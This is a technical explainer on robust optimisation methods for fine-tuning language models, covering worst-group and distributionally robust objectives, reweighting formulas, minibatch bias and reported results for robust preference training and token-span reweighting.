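# Robust optimisation for supervised fine-tuning of language models

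## What standard fine-tuning optimises and what a worst-case objective changes

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a language model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on pairs of prompts and example answers. Standard SFT minimises the model's average error over those pairs. Robust optimisation methods instead minimise its error in a worst case, such as on the group of examples where it does worst or under the most damaging small change to its weights. These methods aim to produce a model that still works when conditions in use differ from those in training.

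Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the mathematics of the field to Herbert Scarf's 1958 work on how much stock a newsvendor should order, knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Fine-tuning is still used to make current language models. *SoFT* (2026) names Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 among the systems whose developers used it to teach tool use and long multi-step tasks.

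### The objective of standard fine-tuning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For any sequence of tokens, the model assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. It writes an answer by picking one token according to these probabilities, adding it to the sequence and repeating. Write $q_t$ for the probability that the model gives to the answer's token at position $t$, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The probability of a whole answer $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product,

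$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = q_1 \, q_2 \cdots q_T,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights of the network, the numbers that training adjusts and on which every $q_t$ depends. The training loss follows in one step, as *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) sets out: take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, and change the sign.

$$\ell(\theta; x, y) = -(\log q_1 + \log q_2 + \cdots + \log q_T)$$

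This quantity is the negative log-likelihood. Suppose an example answer has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. The whole answer has probability 0.36, and the loss is 0.11 + 0.69 + 0.22 = 1.02. Raising the middle probability to 0.9 would lower the loss to 0.43. A single token with probability 0.01 would add 4.6, so improbable tokens can dominate the total.

*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) equivalently describes the loss as comparing the model's probabilities at each position with a target that puts 1 on the token in the example and 0 on every other token in the vocabulary. This target gives no credit for a valid synonym and treats a mistake in the example answer as correct. In addition, the earlier tokens come from the example answer during training, but in use they come from the model's own output,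 including its errors. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, list this mismatch, known as exposure bias, among the inherent limits of SFT, along with overfitting and weak generalisation.

Over a training set of $n$ pairs, standard fine-tuning solves

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

Statisticians call this empirical risk minimisation. The "risk" is the expected loss over the true distribution of requests. Nobody knows that distribution, so the average loss over the sample is used to estimate the risk, as Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024) explain in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*. This assumes that future requests will arrive in roughly the proportions of the training set. The average also gives every pair the same weight, $1/n$. Yu and colleagues write a more general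 objective in which each example and each token has its own weight, and standard SFT is the case where all of these weights equal one. Many robust methods set these weights by a different rule.

Even the standard objective involves a choice about how to weight answers of different lengths. Summing the loss over tokens makes a long answer contribute more than a short one, while averaging it over each answer's tokens removes that advantage.

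### What an average hides

In a simple example, group A makes up 90% of the training data and group B the other 10%. Two candidate models have the following losses.

| | Loss on group A | Loss on group B | Average loss | Worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.42 | 1.5 |
| Model 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.52 | 0.7 |

Standard fine-tuning selects model 1 because its average loss is lower (0.42 against 0.52). An objective that minimises the loss on the worst group selects model 2, which does better on group B but worse on nine examples out of ten. Which model has the lower average loss in use depends on the share $p$ of future requests that come from group B. Model 1 has an average loss of $0.3 + 1.2p$ and model 2 an average loss of $0.5 + 0.2p$, so model 1 is better on average if group B makes up less than a fifth of requests, and model 2 is better if it makes up more.

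Real models show large gaps between average and worst-group accuracy. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They split the data by the correct label and by whether the text contained a negation word such as "never". Test accuracy was 82.5% on average but 65.7% on the worst group. The smallest group had 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples, so it had less than 1% of the weight in the average training loss. On a set of bird photographs, the same standard training reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group.

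A small weight leads to a bad test result less directly than the toy example suggests, though. These models classified nearly every training example correctly in every group, but failed on new examples from the weak groups. Averaging causes the same kind of problem in generative tasks. *STaR-DRO* (2026), on fine-tuning models to produce structured output, warns that a low average loss can hide systematic failure on groups that stay hard throughout training. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds that easy examples can dominate an average, as frequent ones can.

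### The min-max objective

The general worst-case objective replaces the single average with the largest of many:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim Q}\left[\ell(\theta; x, y)\right]$$

Here $Q$ is a candidate distribution of prompts and answers, and $\mathcal{U}$ is the ambiguity set, the set of distributions the method guards against. The inner maximisation finds the distribution in $\mathcal{U}$ on which the current model has the highest expected loss. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. This approach is called distributionally robust optimisation (DRO).

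Kuhn and colleagues place DRO between two older approaches. Stochastic programming minimises the expected loss under one distribution, which it treats as known. Classical robust optimisation uses no probabilities and minimises the loss at the worst value in a set, which often makes its solutions too cautious to be useful in practice. DRO minimises the expected loss under the worst distribution in a set.

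How cautious the result is depends on the size of the ambiguity set. Suppose $\mathcal{U}$ contains every mixture of the two groups in which group B has at most a 15% share. Both models above do worst at 15%, where model 1 has an expected loss of 0.48 and model 2 one of 0.53, so model 1 is still better under the robust objective, as it is under the standard one. If the limit rises to 30%, the losses become 0.66 and 0.56, and model 2 is better. With no limit, the worst mixture is group B alone, because a weighted average can never exceed its largest term. The objective then reduces to the worst-group loss, which group DRO minimises. Sagawa and colleagues caution that a very general ambiguity set can produce a model optimised for implausible distributions at the expense of plausible ones.

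### Three choices that define a robust method

Many methods carry the label "robust", and some of them contain no worst case at all. Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, bring them under one objective,

$$\min_\theta \; \Phi\,\{R_Q(\theta) : Q \in \mathcal{U}\}, \qquad \mathcal{U} = \{Q : \Delta(Q, P_{\text{ref}}) \le \varrho\},$$

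where $R_Q(\theta)$ is the expected loss on examples drawn from $Q$. A method's designer has three things to choose: the reference distribution $P_{\text{ref}}$, the ambiguity set $\mathcal{U}$ around it, and the rule $\Phi$ that turns the whole set into a single number.

The starting point is a reference distribution, and the simplest choice is the training set with equal weight on every example. With few examples, this is a poor stand-in for the real distribution because it gives zero probability to everything missing from the sample. Some methods therefore enrich it. Vicinal risk minimisation adds noise around each training input, Mixup blends pairs of examples, and label smoothing moves a little of the target probability from the labelled answer to the alternatives. In each of these methods, the ambiguity set contains only the enriched distribution, so training minimises an ordinary average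 over it.

The ambiguity set consists of all distributions within a distance $\varrho$ of the reference, as measured by $\Delta$. With $\varrho = 0$ and the training set as reference, the objective is standard fine-tuning. Under a divergence such as Kullback–Leibler, the distributions in the set can only reweight the training examples, which Blanchet and colleagues describe as an adversary with a limited budget for shifting importance from one sample to another. Reweighting cannot produce a kind of request that the training set lacks. A Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move, allows the examples themselves to change. Two methods with the same radius can therefore guard against quite different shifts. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the same point about robust training on human preferences, where the shift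 a method covers depends on the form of the set as well as its radius.

The rule $\Phi$ determines how training uses the set of distributions. A pessimistic rule takes the maximum, as in the min-max objective. An optimistic rule takes the minimum and trains on the most favourable distribution in the set, which can make sense when the data contains errors. Blanchet and colleagues explain the difference by timing. If the distribution changes after training, the developer has to commit first and should prepare for the worst. If errors entered the data before training, the developer moves second and can try to correct them by looking for a nearby distribution that the model fits well.

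Suppose again that group B's share can lie anywhere from 0 to 30%. A pessimistic rule compares the two models at 30% and selects model 2. An optimistic rule compares them at 0%, where the losses are 0.3 and 0.5, and selects model 1. If group B consists of correctly answered questions in a rare dialect, the pessimistic rule is right. But if it consists of questions that careless annotators answered wrongly, a high loss on it is desirable, and the pessimistic rule would train the model hardest on the errors. The loss values are the same in both cases, so the choice between the rules has to rest on outside knowledge of the data.

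The common notation also shows when two methods duplicate each other. For linear models with squared loss, Hanselle and colleagues prove that adding Gaussian noise to the inputs is the same as penalising large coefficients, and that Mixup does not change the best solution. They also show that Mixup can change it under cross-entropy, the type of loss that fine-tuning uses, so equivalences from simple models are a weak guide to fine-tuning. In their experiments on image classification and models of human preference, no single method was best throughout.

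One important family lies outside this scheme. The framework varies distributions of data, while methods such as sharpness-aware minimisation vary the network. They solve

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho} \; L(\theta + \epsilon),$$

where $L$ is the usual average loss and $\epsilon$ a small change to the weights. The min-max structure is the same, but the average over examples stays as it was.

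### The failures that robust methods target

Five failures of standard fine-tuning motivate most of the work in this field. They call for different things to vary.

| Failure | What happens | What the remedy varies |
|---|---|---|
| Weak performance on rare groups | A high loss on a small part of the data vanishes in the average | Data weights: more on weak groups or high-loss examples |
| Sensitivity to wording | Two phrasings of one request lead to different answers | Inputs: other wordings, or small changes to the input's internal representation |
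| Reliance on shortcuts | The model uses a cue that accompanies right answers only in the training data | Data weights: more on examples that break the cue |
| Wrong training answers | The model reproduces the errors of its examples | Data weights: less on suspect examples |
| Loss of earlier abilities | Training on a narrow task erodes general skills | Weights of the network: the worst nearby setting, or a limit on how far they move |

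Prompt wording can have as large an effect as group membership. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) fine-tuned a small model, Llama3.2-1B, with one prompt template per dataset and tested it on unseen tasks under several templates. Its score for overlap with the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.479 on average and 0.210 with the worst template. Shortcuts are harder to spot, because the model seems to work until the cue it relies on stops predicting the answer. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a training set in which most correct answers happen to contain a year, so the model may learn to insert years.

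Wrong answers do damage because standard SFT treats all pairs as equally reliable. *REALM* (2026) notes that it therefore learns the mistakes of the least expert annotators too. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025), models fine-tuned on data with only 10% incorrect answers fell well below the original GPT-4o in both technical performance and safety.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's earlier abilities even when the data is flawless. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) compared 19 fine-tuned models with the models they were trained from. Scores on general abilities fell by 33.2 percentage points on average. After a version of Qwen3-8B was fine-tuned to estimate the nutrients in meals, it recognised that an input was not about food only 10.7% of the time, down from 99.6%. The nutrition models' results were extreme and raised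 the average loss. They accounted for two of the eleven general measures, which fell by about 75 points each. The other nine, for mathematics and code models, fell by about 24 points on average.

### How researchers measure robustness

The *worst-group score* is a model's score on the group where it does worst. Measuring it requires a test set with group labels, and the result can mislead because it is the minimum of several noisy estimates. If a model has a true accuracy of exactly 80% on each of ten groups, and each group has 200 test examples, the lowest measured accuracy will typically be about 76%, and chance alone will determine which group it comes from.

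Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, examined how reliable claims of improvement in the worst-group score are. They studied prompt optimisation, but fine-tuning studies use the same score. On a test of toxic-comment detection, the best of 36 prompts raised the worst-group score by 1.9 percentage points. If all 36 prompts had been equally good, noise alone would have given the best one an average gain of 2.7 points. The score can also understate improvement. In a multilingual version of the task, one prompt improved accuracy on Amharic, initially the weakest language, by 6.1 points, but the worst-group score rose by only 2.4 because German had become the weakest. The number of groups also matters. When they divided one set of test examples into ten random groups, the number of statistically significant gains fell from 17 to none, although the model's predictions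 had not changed. A sensible precaution is to report the change for the initially weakest group alongside the change in the worst-group score.

The corresponding measure for sensitivity to phrasing is the *worst-wording score*. Researchers write several templates for the same task, score the model under each, and report the lowest score, usually with the best and the average. Sadrieh and Štefánik found that the gap between best and worst stayed at 40–57% of performance under all the training methods they compared. But each template's score is an average over examples, so it can hide sensitivity to wording on individual questions. If a model answers the first of two questions correctly only under template A, and the second only under template B, both templates score 50% and the gap is zero, even though whether the model answers each question correctly depends on the template.

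Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, measures this directly with a variance for each example. If $s_{jl}$ is the score on example $j$ under template $l$, and $\bar{s}_j$ is its mean over the $k$ templates, the variance is

$$v_j = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{l=1}^{k} (s_{jl} - \bar{s}_j)^2.$$

In the two-question case, the variance equals 0.25 for both questions, the highest value possible. Such interactions between template and example made up 54% of the variability that Sadrieh observed. However, a question that the model gets wrong under every wording has a variance of zero, so a model that fails consistently looks stable. Sadrieh therefore also computes the variance over only those examples that the model solves under at least one template. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) had earlier introduced a benchmark that rewords individual queries rather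 than the instructions for a task, and found it difficult to predict which version would do worst.

The *out-of-distribution score* comes from a test that differs from the training data in a known way. Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, fine-tuned two models on a card game in which the player combines four cards by arithmetic to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the out-of-distribution test. Llama-3.2-11B reached 17.52% accuracy under the changed rule early in fine-tuning and fell to 8.97% by the end, while its accuracy under the original rule kept rising. The peak is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose that checkpoint for its out-of-distribution score. One altered rule in one game is also a narrow test. The loss curves show the same pattern and don't depend on the choice of checkpoint.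 For both models, the loss under the new rule fell for about 100 training steps, then climbed almost steadily and ended above its starting value. The in-distribution loss declined smoothly throughout, so a developer watching only that loss would have had no reason to stop training.

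## Giving more weight to high-loss examples

Training sets rarely label everything that makes an example hard, such as dialect, topic or annotator skill. Without such labels, a developer cannot identify the groups on which the model will do badly. DRO can work without groups by using the loss on each example. The ambiguity set then contains every moderate reweighting of the training examples, and the worst reweighting gives more weight to those the model currently predicts badly.

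Write $\ell_i$ for the loss on example $i$, and let $q_1, \dots, q_n$ be non-negative weights that add up to 1. For reweightings, the min-max objective becomes

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{q:\, D(q) \le \rho} \; \sum_{i=1}^n q_i \, \ell_i(\theta),$$

where $D(q)$ measures how far the weights lie from equality. The permitted weights form a ball of radius $\rho$ around equal weighting. With 100,000 examples, the inner problem has 100,000 unknowns, but for the common choices of $D$ it reduces to a search over a single number.

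### Three balls and their formulas

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) ball uses $D(q) = \sum_i q_i \log(n q_i)$. This is 0 for equal weights and $\log n$ when one example has all the weight. To solve the inner problem, attach a price $\tau$ to the divergence and maximise

$$\sum_i q_i \ell_i - \tau \Big( \sum_i q_i \log(n q_i) - \rho \Big).$$

At the maximum, $\log(n q_i)$ equals $\ell_i/\tau$ plus a constant that is the same for all examples. The weights are therefore proportional to $\exp(\ell_i/\tau)$. Putting them back into the expression and choosing the best price gives

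$$\max_{q:\, D(q) \le \rho} \sum_i q_i \ell_i = \min_{\tau > 0} \left\{ \tau\rho + \tau \log \frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{\ell_i/\tau} \right\}.$$

*Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) proves that the two sides are exactly equal for any finite set of losses.

If a batch has four examples with losses 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 2.8, the mean loss is 1.0. At $\tau = 1$ the exponentials of the losses are 1.22, 1.49, 1.82 and 16.44, so the weights are about 0.06, 0.07, 0.09 and 0.78, and the weighted loss is 2.29. $\tau$ acts as a temperature, so the hardest example's weight falls to 0.30 at $\tau = 10$ and rises to 0.97 at $\tau = 0.5$.

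Many implementations fix $\tau$ and drop the search over it. The remaining term is the tilted loss that Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, study as an objective in its own right:

$$\tilde{R}(t;\theta) = \frac{1}{t} \log \frac{1}{n} \sum_i e^{t\,\ell_i(\theta)}, \qquad t = 1/\tau.$$

As $t$ approaches 0, this becomes the average loss, and as $t$ grows, it approaches the largest loss. Negative values of $t$ give less weight to high-loss examples, and the result approaches the smallest loss as $t$ becomes more negative. Hanselle and colleagues divide a batch into parts and apply the same formula to the mean loss of each part. If every part holds one example, the result is the KL method above.

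Conditional value at risk (CVaR) caps the weights instead. No example may receive more than $1/(\alpha n)$, so the worst case spreads all the weight evenly over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the examples. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the batch above gives weights of 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.5 and a CVaR of 1.7. The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula computes the same quantity without sorting:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_{\eta} \left\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha n} \sum_i \max(\ell_i - \eta,\, 0) \right\}.$$

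Only examples with losses above the threshold $\eta$ count. In the example, the objective is 2.0 when $\eta = 0$ and 1.9 when $\eta = 1$. Any value of $\eta$ between 0.4 and 0.6 gives the minimum, 1.7, because exactly half of the examples then have losses above $\eta$.

The chi-squared ball uses $D(q) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (n q_i - 1)^2$. The same price argument now makes each weight a linear function of the loss, cut off at zero:

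$$q_i \propto \max(\ell_i - \eta,\, 0).$$

For the computable form, note that $n \sum_i q_i^2 = 1 + D(q)$, which is at most $1 + \rho$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds the weighted loss for any threshold $\eta$, and the best threshold makes the bound exact:

$$\max_{q:\, D(q) \le \rho} \sum_i q_i \ell_i = \min_{\eta} \left\{ \eta + \sqrt{1+\rho}\, \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n} \textstyle\sum_i \max(\ell_i - \eta,\, 0)^2} \right\}.$$

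When the radius is small enough that no weight reaches zero, this simplifies to the mean loss plus $\sqrt{\rho}$ times the standard deviation of the losses, so the objective penalises uneven performance. In the batch, the standard deviation is 1.05, so a radius of 1 gives a worst-case loss of 2.05. A radius of 2.43 raises the threshold to 0.4, which gives the two easiest examples zero weight and the other two weights of 0.08 and 0.92.

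| Objective | Weight on 0.2 | Weight on 0.4 | Weight on 0.6 | Weight on 2.8 | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| CVaR, worst half | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.7 |
| Chi-squared, $\rho = 1$ | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.68 | 2.05 |
| KL, $\tau = 1$ | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.78 | 2.29 |

The methods can't be ranked by the last column, since each has its own setting for how far the weights may move. It is more useful to compare how they respond to an extreme loss. If the hardest example had a loss of 5.8 instead of 2.8, the CVaR weights would not change and the chi-squared weight on that example would still be 0.68, but the KL weight at $\tau = 1$ would rise to 0.99. This jump comes from holding the temperature fixed. With a fixed radius, doubling every loss doubles the best $\tau$ and leaves the weights unchanged, whereas with a fixed temperature the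 weights are more uneven when losses are large and become more even as training reduces them.

### Training in minibatches

Fine-tuning processes a small batch of examples at a time, so the usual algorithm applies the formulas within each batch:

1. Draw $n$ examples and compute the loss on each.
2. Compute the worst-case weights for those $n$ losses.
3. Hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the weighted loss $\sum_i q_i \ell_i$.
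4. Update the model and draw the next batch.

Holding the weights fixed in the third step gives the exact gradient. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient of a maximum over the weights equals the gradient with the weights fixed at the values that attain it. The second step takes almost no extra compute because the losses are already available.

Small batches underestimate CVaR on average. Suppose a large training set contains the four losses above in equal numbers, so that its CVaR over the worst half is 1.7. The estimate from a random batch of two is the larger of its two losses. Over the 16 equally likely pairs, the larger loss is 2.8 seven times, 0.6 five times, 0.4 three times and 0.2 once, so the average estimate is 1.5. A batch of one gives its only example a weight of 1, so the average estimate falls to the mean loss of 1.0 and the method is the same as standard fine-tuning.

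Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the bias to the threshold. The full objective uses one value of $\eta$ for the whole training set, but the batch estimate fits $\eta$ separately to each batch's losses, which can only lower the result. For CVaR, they bound the bias by a multiple of $B/\sqrt{\alpha n}$, where $B$ is the largest possible loss. For a chi-squared ball, the bias shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, or as $1/n$ if a penalty on the divergence replaces the fixed radius.

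These bounds are not very informative when the tail is thin. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and a batch of 16, the cap on each weight is 1.25, which has no effect because the weights sum to 1. The batch objective is then the largest loss, and lowering $\alpha$ further does not change it. A thin tail also makes the gradient noisier, because only about $\alpha n$ examples contribute to it.

In practice the bias may matter less than the theory allows. Levy and colleagues trained linear classifiers on images of digits and on labelled photographs from ImageNet, and found the bias negligible with batches as small as 10. Their batch methods needed 9 to 36 times fewer gradient computations than methods that use the full dataset at every step. They also tested an estimator that avoids the batch bias, but it was noisier and performed worse than the ordinary batch method with a well-tuned batch size. Their convergence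 guarantees assume convex losses, which language models don't have, and the bounds assume a maximum loss, which the negative log-likelihood lacks.

Memory limits make the problem more pressing for large models. Developers often process one or two examples at a time on each processor and add up the gradients afterwards. If the code computes the weights within each of these small pieces, the effective batch size is only the size of the piece. One fix is to collect all the losses in a first pass, before computing any gradients. For CVaR, treating $\eta$ as an extra trainable parameter takes less computation. The Rockafellar–Uryasev objective is then an ordinary average over examples, so even a batch of one gives an unbiased estimate of it. However, Levy and colleagues' analysis gives this approach a worse guarantee for small $\alpha$.

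### When robust training returns the ordinary classifier

A deeper objection is that, for classification, optimising the DRO objective over these balls can still give the classifier that is best for the original training distribution, as Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) prove in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*.

Their first theorem concerns the error rate, where every example has a loss of 0 or 1. Since all errors have the same loss, the worst case depends only on how many there are. For a chi-squared ball of radius 1, an error rate $e$ of at most one half gives a worst-case error rate of $e + \sqrt{e(1-e)}$. A classifier with 10% errors has a worst case of 40%, and one with 20% has a worst case of 60%. For any model, the worst-case error rate ranks classifiers in the same order as the ordinary error rate until it reaches 100%, after which all classifiers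 have the same worst case.

Training uses a smooth loss instead of the error rate, and a second theorem covers that case under stronger assumptions. If the loss belongs to a broad class that includes cross-entropy, the model can represent any function, and the true data distribution is known, then there is a robust solution that predicts the same class as the best ordinary classifier on almost every input. A third theorem gives a weaker result for finite data and limited models with a single numerical output, as in two-class problems. Any stationary point of robust training is also a stationary point of standard training with a steeper loss, one that reacts more strongly to badly predicted examples. The resulting classifier can differ from the ordinary one, mainly in being more sensitive to outliers.

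Hu and colleagues tested linear classifiers on eight datasets with a KL ball. Unstructured DRO had a higher average error than standard training on all eight. Its error under the worst shift in class proportions was higher than standard training's on five datasets, the same on one and lower on two. On satellite images, this error was 39.5% with standard training and 47.9% with DRO. Their remedy is to make examples in the same group share a weight, but the proofs rely on being able to weight each example separately.

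A language model chooses among tokens, so part of this result applies to it, but how much depends on the scoring. If each prompt gets one deterministic answer that counts as right or wrong, the first theorem applies directly, and the checkpoint with the best worst-case accuracy over a ball of reweightings is also the one with the best average accuracy. The equivalence fails if a prompt's score can take intermediate values, such as the share of sampled answers that are correct, or if the score is the negative log-likelihood itself. In the log-likelihood case, training and testing use the same loss, as in ordinary regression, where Hu and colleagues accept that DRO can give real robustness but is sensitive to outliers.

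Robust training can also change a model's output probabilities without changing its most probable answer. Suppose the training data answers a prompt with A in 70% of cases and B in 30%. A model with enough capacity learns those proportions under standard training. Under a chi-squared ball of radius 0.05, the worst case shifts weight towards B, which has higher loss because it is rarer, and predicting about 60% and 40% minimises the worst-case loss. The model still answers A if it always gives its most probable answer, but it answers B more often if it samples. This is useful if B is a valid minority answer and harmful if it is a mistake.

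### Robust preference training

Most uses of these methods on large language models are in preference training and reinforcement learning, which usually follow SFT. These stages do not train a model to imitate example answers, so their results are indirect evidence about SFT. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) covers another related case, using the same kind of reweighting to emphasise the most damaging attacks during safety training.

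In preference training, each example contains a prompt, a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the loss

$$-\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} \right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the comparison. The loss falls as the model raises the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

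Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, apply the KL weights to this loss with a fixed temperature and call the method KLDPO. A second version uses a Wasserstein ball, which lets the examples themselves change. In a small test with GPT-2, they trained on preferences that mostly rewarded text expressing fear and evaluated on mixtures that increasingly rewarded anger. DPO did best close to the training mixture and got worse further from it, while the robust versions stayed steady.

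They also trained three Llama models on preferences from an automatic scorer and tested them on six standard benchmarks. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Model and method | Instruction following (IFEval) | Mathematics (MATH) | Multistep reasoning (MUSR) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, DPO with early stopping | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 1B, KLDPO, $\tau = 0.05$ | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
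| 3B, DPO | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 3B, KLDPO, $\tau = 0.005$ | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 8B, DPO | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 8B, KLDPO, $\tau = 0.01$ | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.37 |

Instruction following improved greatly at every model size, but multistep reasoning scores fell at every size, by 8 points on the largest model. The 8B model scored only 3% in mathematics after DPO, so some of KLDPO's gain there may come from doing less damage rather than from robustness to a shift in preferences. The temperatures are also extreme. At $\tau = 0.005$, a pair whose loss is 0.05 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times the weight, so each update is close to training on the single pair with the highest loss.

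Theory suggested that this robustness might need far more data. Xu and colleagues proved that the error in the estimated weights of a simplified model shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for ordinary DPO. At those rates, halving the error takes 16 times as much data instead of 4 times. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) identifies a gap in the earlier proofs, which apply bounds for a fixed model to a model chosen from the data. It uses a different argument to prove the $n^{-1/2}$ rate for the robust methods, so the slower rate came from the proof technique. Both analyses assume that the log-probability of an answer is linear in known features, up to normalisation, so neither covers a full language model.

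Sahu and Wells also propose a method called DRO-REBEL. The model writes two answers to a prompt, a reward function scores both, and training uses least squares to fit the change in the answers' relative log-probability to the difference in their rewards. The robust version gives more weight to pairs with a large squared error. Sahu and Wells report that DRO-REBEL outperformed earlier robust and non-robust methods on the emotion task, on several automatically scored objectives and on a dataset of helpful and harmless answers.

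The ball can also cover just one uncertain part of the data. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) argues that varying prompts, answers and preferences together makes training too cautious, because it guards against combinations that hardly ever occur. Its method, DPO-PRO, keeps the distribution of prompts and answers fixed and varies only the probability $q$ that annotators prefer the first answer. The worst-case probability within a chi-squared ball is $q + \sqrt{\rho q(1-q)}$ or $q - \sqrt{\rho q(1-q)}$, whichever contradicts the model, kept between 0 and 1. With $\rho = 0.1$, $q$ can move from 0.50 to 0.66 when annotators are evenly split, but it does not move when they are unanimous. This penalises the model for being confident where annotators disagree. If the data has only one yes-or-no label per pair, the method is identical to DPO.

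To test it, Kim and colleagues reversed some of the preferences in a public dataset and trained a model of about 3 billion parameters. With 60% reversed, DPO-PRO beat DPO on all three measures. Its best win rate according to a reward model was 24.1%, against 21.8% for DPO. With 30% reversed, however, both DPO and an earlier robust variant, DrDPO, beat every version of DPO-PRO on all three measures. On clean data, the result depended on the radius and the measure. The method therefore helped most when the majority of labels were wrong, which is rare in practice.

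In a second test, a model wrote reward functions for a maternal health programme whose staff can make only a limited number of calls. DPO won 55.0% of comparisons on clean data against 35.3% for DPO-PRO, but with 30% of preferences reversed, DPO-PRO led by 63.9% to 45.0%. DPO-PRO's score nearly doubled when the data got worse, which is odd and suggests that the comparison is noisy. The published version, *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2026), also reports that the method performed about as well as one that has the model critique its own output, with much less computation at inference.

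### Reweighting parts of an answer

Averaging the loss over a long answer can dilute one decisive error among many routine steps. Distributionally robust token optimisation (DRTO; Jin, Hu and Paschalidis) therefore reweights spans of tokens within answers. It builds on RTO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards the model for every token it writes. DRTO starts a new span where the model gave the chosen token a probability below 0.05, with at least 16 tokens per span and at most 8 spans per answer. It averages the training loss within each span, then applies a KL or chi-squared ball to the span losses in the batch.

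The researchers trained Llama3-8B on 10,000 mathematics examples. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, the chi-squared version solved 22.4%, the KL version 18.8% and RTO 18.0%. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the 4.4-point gap between the chi-squared version and RTO amounts to 22 problems, so chance could account for a good part of it. The results were stronger on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, where the two robust versions solved 78.7% and 77.3% and RTO solved 73.2%. Splitting answers into spans seems to matter on the harder test, since both robust versions solved 18.6% of MATH-500 when they reweighted whole answers. The robust versions took 16–17% longer to train than RTO.

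On the mathematics tests, both robust versions beat SFT alone, which scored 61.4% on GSM8K and 17.4% on MATH-500. In a separate experiment on code with Qwen3-8B, SFT scored 40.5% on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. The KL version matched that score and the chi-squared version fell slightly below it, so their gains over RTO only brought them back to about the level of SFT.

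### What carries over to supervised fine-tuning

The formulas use only a list of losses, so they apply to the negative log-likelihood without change. Researchers have also tried the general idea in language-model training. *DataFlex* (2026) cites a strategy by Sow and colleagues that gives higher-loss samples larger weights and reports faster convergence and better overall performance. However, a high loss means different things in these settings.

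The DPO loss compares the model with its own starting point. Every preference pair therefore starts with the same loss, $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, and later differences show where training has made more or less progress. The SFT loss has no such common baseline. A poem has many acceptable next words, so it will have a higher loss than a multiplication table even for an excellent model. A robust objective can therefore keep giving high weight to examples that are inherently unpredictable, even when the model has nothing more to learn from them.

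In reinforcement learning, a high loss usually means that a stretch of text received less reward than expected, and training makes that text less likely. In SFT, it means that the model gave the text a low probability, and training makes the text more likely. DRTO's success with giving more weight to the model's own failures is therefore weak evidence for giving more weight to improbable passages in answers the model didn't write.

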